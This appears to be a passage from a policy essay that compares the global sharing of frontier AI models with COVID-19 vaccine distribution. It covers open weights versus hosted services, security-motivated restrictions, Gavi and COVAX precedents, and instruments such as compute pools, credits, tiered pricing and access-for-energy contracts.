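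Voters have so far put less pressure on governments over AI than over vaccines. In early 2021 people were afraid of dying before their turn for a vaccine came. Having last year's AI model makes few people fear for their lives, so a government can let foreigners use the newest one with little political risk. The June ban shows that a government can cut foreigners off, but it is poor evidence that one will do so to leave more for its own people, since officials gave security as the reason and Americans lost access too.

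### A dose, a service and a file

How closely AI resembles vaccine depends on whether a model reaches foreigners as a service or as a file of published weights.

| | Vaccine dose | Model offered as a service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's use leave less for others? | Yes | Yes, while computing power is short | No, but running them takes computing power |
| Can the giver take it back? | Not after delivery | At any time | No |
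| Does the shortage end? | It did after about a year | For each model, but not for the newest | The file is never scarce, but it lags behind the best models |
| What are the substitutes? | Chinese, Russian and Indian vaccines | Rival services and published weights | Other published weights |
| What do newcomers lack most? | Know-how | Know-how, chips and data to build a rival | Computing power and skilled staff to run them |

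A promise to share vaccines has to hold only until the doses arrive, because people stay vaccinated whatever the donor does next. A promise of AI access has to hold for as long as anyone depends on it, and either the service's owner or the owner's government can end that access. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, Washington can suspend a flagship model with little notice. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than before. The closest parallel in the vaccine record is the Bangladeshis who had one dose and could not get the second.

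A developer's power to withdraw access makes that access less reliable for the recipient, but it also makes it easier to share a model early. The developer can let a foreign hospital try a risky model under supervision and end access if somebody misuses it. If access were impossible to take back, like a vaccine once injected, a careful developer might not offer it at all.

Substitutes are better for AI than they were for vaccines, at least on price. Sinopharm's vaccine cost poorer countries more than Pfizer's, whereas anyone can download the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models without paying for each use. Munga reports that developers have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen but chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, partly because Gemma fits on a phone.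 Uses like this depend little on who has the most advanced model.

However, some of these substitutes depend on the models they would replace, whereas China's vaccines did not depend on Pfizer's in this way. According to Leicht, developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies restrict access to prevent distillation, the alternatives could fall further behind just when more countries need them.

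Legal permission mattered less than know-how for vaccines, and it matters even less for frontier AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two inventions. In the early 1600s, a family of barber-surgeons in London developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. Frontier models are more like the forceps. Their developers protect them mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret, so a patent waiver would release almost nothing.

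AI is in one respect much easier to share than a vaccine. A vaccine recipe is of little use to a factory that has not learned the process, but model weights are the finished product, and anyone with suitable computers can run them the day they are published. Weights are therefore closer to a public good than vaccine doses are, although the chips needed to run them are private goods, just as doses are. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, stress that an open licence doesn't give real access to people who lack computing power, data and expertise. They also report that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good, a label for open technology that serves development.

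### When sharing endangers the giver

Vaccinating foreigners usually helps the country that sends the doses. Research by the consultancy Eurasia Group, cited in Fortune (2021), found that leaving poorer countries without vaccine would also significantly damage the economies of rich ones. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (2023) models when a country gains by giving doses away, weighing the effects of sharing against those of travel between regions. The paper argues that COVAX failed partly because its rich members had no clear incentive to share.

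Giving foreigners a powerful AI model can make the giver less safe. Somebody could use it to attack the giver's power grid or help develop a biological weapon, and vaccine doses carried no such risk. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse might even outweigh the benefits of sharing.

The risk of misuse makes the argument from vaccines stronger as a forecast. Rich governments kept doses at home even though sharing would have helped them a little, so they will presumably be less willing to share something that could hurt them. But the same risk makes the argument much weaker as a criticism, because not every refusal to share a frontier model repeats the favouritism of 2021. A government that vaccinated healthy 25-year-olds while old people died abroad was favouring its own citizens, whereas one that withholds a model because criminals could use it against hospitals may be protecting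 foreigners too. Poorer countries might even suffer most from misuse, as Dennis and colleagues note, because they have fewer resources to deal with it.

In 2021 anyone could compare vaccination rates and see which countries were going first, but outsiders can seldom check a government's security reasons for restricting an AI model, because the evidence is usually secret. A government can therefore cite a genuine danger while acting from a selfish motive. Leicht expects that once American officials control access, they will eventually use it to get their way in unrelated disputes. Dennis and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which a government imposes new controls and then offers to relax them in return for concessions.

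A restriction's details can hint at its motive. A security restriction should depend on what a user might do with the model, not just on the user's nationality. It should also end once safeguards deal with the danger, or once an equally capable model is freely available elsewhere. By this standard, Anthropic had good grounds for limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. The June ban was far too broad, because it treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service.

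Sharing AI can also make the giver safer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that spreading models with defensive cyber abilities could stop attacks before they cross borders. They compare this with the United States sharing satellite position data, even with China, to prevent collisions. But the same model may also help attackers, so sharing it can raise one risk while lowering another.

A security objection also rules out only some kinds of sharing. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the inputs to AI, such as chips and data, sharing access to the models, and sharing the money they earn. In 2021 a country could not keep a vaccine dose and still protect a foreigner with it, but a government that withholds a dangerous model could still share some of the revenue, or the medicines and software fixes that the model helped to produce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is morally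 entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they don't specify how. If they are right, a good reason to refuse access to a model doesn't seem to justify sharing nothing.

### Four possible worlds

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that two variables should guide middle-sized countries: how fast the best models improve, and how far ahead of cheap alternatives they are. Together these give four possible worlds. Suppose that in each world, American companies stop serving a middle-income country.

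| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | It switches to an open model and loses little | It goes without the best model, but that model is still worth having when access returns |
| Fast progress | It switches, but has to keep replacing its tools | It falls further behind every month |

Where the gap is small, the country has a good alternative, so the vaccine surplus of 2022, when delivery mattered more than supply, is a better guide than the shortage of 2021. Using AI requires electricity, internet connections and trained staff, much as delivering vaccines required nurses and refrigerators. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that poorer countries can still adopt AI if they improve governance and give businesses the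 right conditions to use it.

Slow progress with a large gap most closely matches the vaccine situation in 2021. The best model stays the best for years, so late access is still valuable, as it was with the first vaccines. There is time to build more capacity, and an early place in the queue clearly helps. Most of the vaccine lessons about contracts, reserved shares and delivery dates would apply with little change.

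Winter-Levy calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World", and expects that the United States would then have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict access to the best systems. The vaccine record is a reasonable guide to how the holders of those systems would behave, but not to remedies. A country that waited in 2021 eventually got the same vaccine as everyone else. In Chokepoint World, a country that waited would get a model after its competitors and attackers had moved on to better ones, so a donation or licence that took a year to arrive would be worth little.

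These matches are inferences from a single shortage, not findings by Winter-Levy, and the world of late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into one category. Progress is fast, but the size of the gap depends on the task. It is small enough for the Ugandan developer to work with free models. But in April, Anthropic thought its lead in finding unknown software weaknesses was large enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

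### What writers on AI benefit sharing take from vaccines

Proposals for sharing AI tend to draw on Gavi's routine work more than on COVAX, which Gavi helped run. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly, and cites Gavi as an example. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes a similar body for computing power and praises Gavi's governance for "ensuring that all voices are heard". Dennis and colleagues list Gavi, CEPI and the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, as inspirations for a global AI fund. They also mention vaccine subsidies as a precedent, but the study they cite is from 2002, long before COVAX.

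Gavi's ordinary work is an encouraging precedent, but not for a shortage. It mostly buys established vaccines for children, and rich countries rarely compete with it for the same doses. Under COVAX, much the same organisation had to buy vaccines that every country wanted at once, and most of its doses came late. The praise for Gavi's inclusiveness also does not apply well to COVAX, because the 92 funded economies had little influence on the scheme's strategy. Anyone who copies Gavi for frontier AI needs to decide whether to plan for ordinary supply or for a shortage. Dennis and colleagues do not discuss COVAX, so this warning is an inference from evaluations of the scheme.

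Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more pessimistic about global health in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They write that poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products in return. They think AI is heading the same way, partly because governments treat it as a matter of national security. They ask whether a country such as India could use its huge market to demand better terms.

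Other writers treat sharing as part of an exchange. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that many international agreements amount to a deal, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests offering AI resources to countries that sign a safety treaty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) works out a version based on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which only countries that met agreed safety standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while even the most specialised nuclear goods have at least six manufacturers.

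Unlike COVAX, a safety treaty based on this bargain would give the supplier a continuing reason to keep its promise, because recipients could drop the safety standards if the chips stopped coming. Rich countries joined COVAX for insurance, which lost its value once their own vaccines worked. But the supplier could also use the treaty to make ever greater demands, and Dennis and colleagues note that the nuclear treaty has left lasting inequalities that other states increasingly dispute.

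### The vaccine instruments and their AI counterparts

| Vaccine instrument | AI counterpart | Weakness that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled buying | A shared pool of computing power | The richest countries buy for themselves |
| Dose donation | Free credits for using a model | Donors give what they can spare, when they can spare it |
| Voluntary licence | Weights that a developer publishes or licenses | Owners of the best products stay out |
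| Compulsory licence | A legal order to provide access | The order can't reach what the company keeps abroad |
| Tiered pricing | Lower prices in poorer countries | Customers who pay less may wait longer |
| Bilateral contract | Data centres in exchange for guaranteed access | Countries with little to offer get no guarantee |

One advantage of pooling computing power rather than vaccines is that chips last for years, so a later export halt can't easily take back those already installed. COVAX needed new shipments every month. But a pool can run only the models whose weights it has. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could combine their resources to build competitive models of their own, though keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

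India plans to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that an Indian speaker at a February 2026 session outlined a shared-access platform called "Maitri". India exported vaccines under the same name in early 2021, but stopped when it needed the doses itself. Any foreign users of the new platform should ask what happens to their share when Indian demand rises.

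Free credits have much in common with donated doses. A company can hand them out while its servers are idle and stop when paying customers need the capacity. It can also value them at the full list price, much as some governments could report surplus vaccine as aid at more than they had paid for it. Dennis and colleagues list the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as an advantage of cloud computing. But it makes supply unpredictable for the recipient, a problem health ministries also had with doses that arrived at short notice. A donor could avoid most of these problems by guaranteeing a fixed amount of computing power every month for several years.

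Credits alone are also of limited use, as vaccines were without syringes. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a framework for financing computing power, data and algorithms together.

C-TAP, WHO's technology pool, mostly attracted products whose owners had few better offers. This is less of a problem for published AI weights, because Alibaba and Google give away strong models, though the leading American developers still hold back their best ones. Publishing weights is the firmest commitment to sharing a developer can make because it is the hardest to reverse, but that also makes it the riskiest when the model could do serious harm.

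Compulsory access would probably achieve the least. A government can override a patent within its own borders, but it can't seize weights stored on a server in the United States. If it ordered an American company to serve its citizens, the company would still have to obey an American ban. Only the developer's own government could force it to share, just as only the US government could have pressed Moderna to explain its process.

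Uniform prices already keep many people out. At the January 2025 price of 20 dollars a month, a year's ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations benchmark for broadband, under which a service should cost no more than 2 per cent of average income. A 20-dollar monthly subscription meets that benchmark only where average income is at least 12,000 dollars a year, close to the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country.

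Lower prices for poorer countries would help, but customers elsewhere could claim them by using a virtual private network to disguise their location. Vaccine makers handled a similar problem, resale, with contract clauses. Low prices may also delay poorer countries' access more than they did for vaccines. A vaccine company that serves a poorer customer first can usually still sell to the richer one later. But an AI company can't store unused computing time, so when chips are short, each request it answers at the low price permanently displaces one it could have answered at the high price.

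Leicht proposes something close to an advance purchase agreement. An allied country would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contract that guarantees it access to their newest models. A company that broke the contract would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any American government order to do so. That loss would be a heavier penalty than the 10 euros a dose that AstraZeneca faced. The new data centres would also add to the world's supply of computing power, as the best early vaccine contracts added to the supply of vaccines.

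But the proposal suits countries with energy and money to spare. Many developing countries already have high public debts, as the Center for Global Development points out, and little room for costly AI policies. Low-income countries signed hardly any vaccine contracts of their own and would probably sign few contracts under this proposal.
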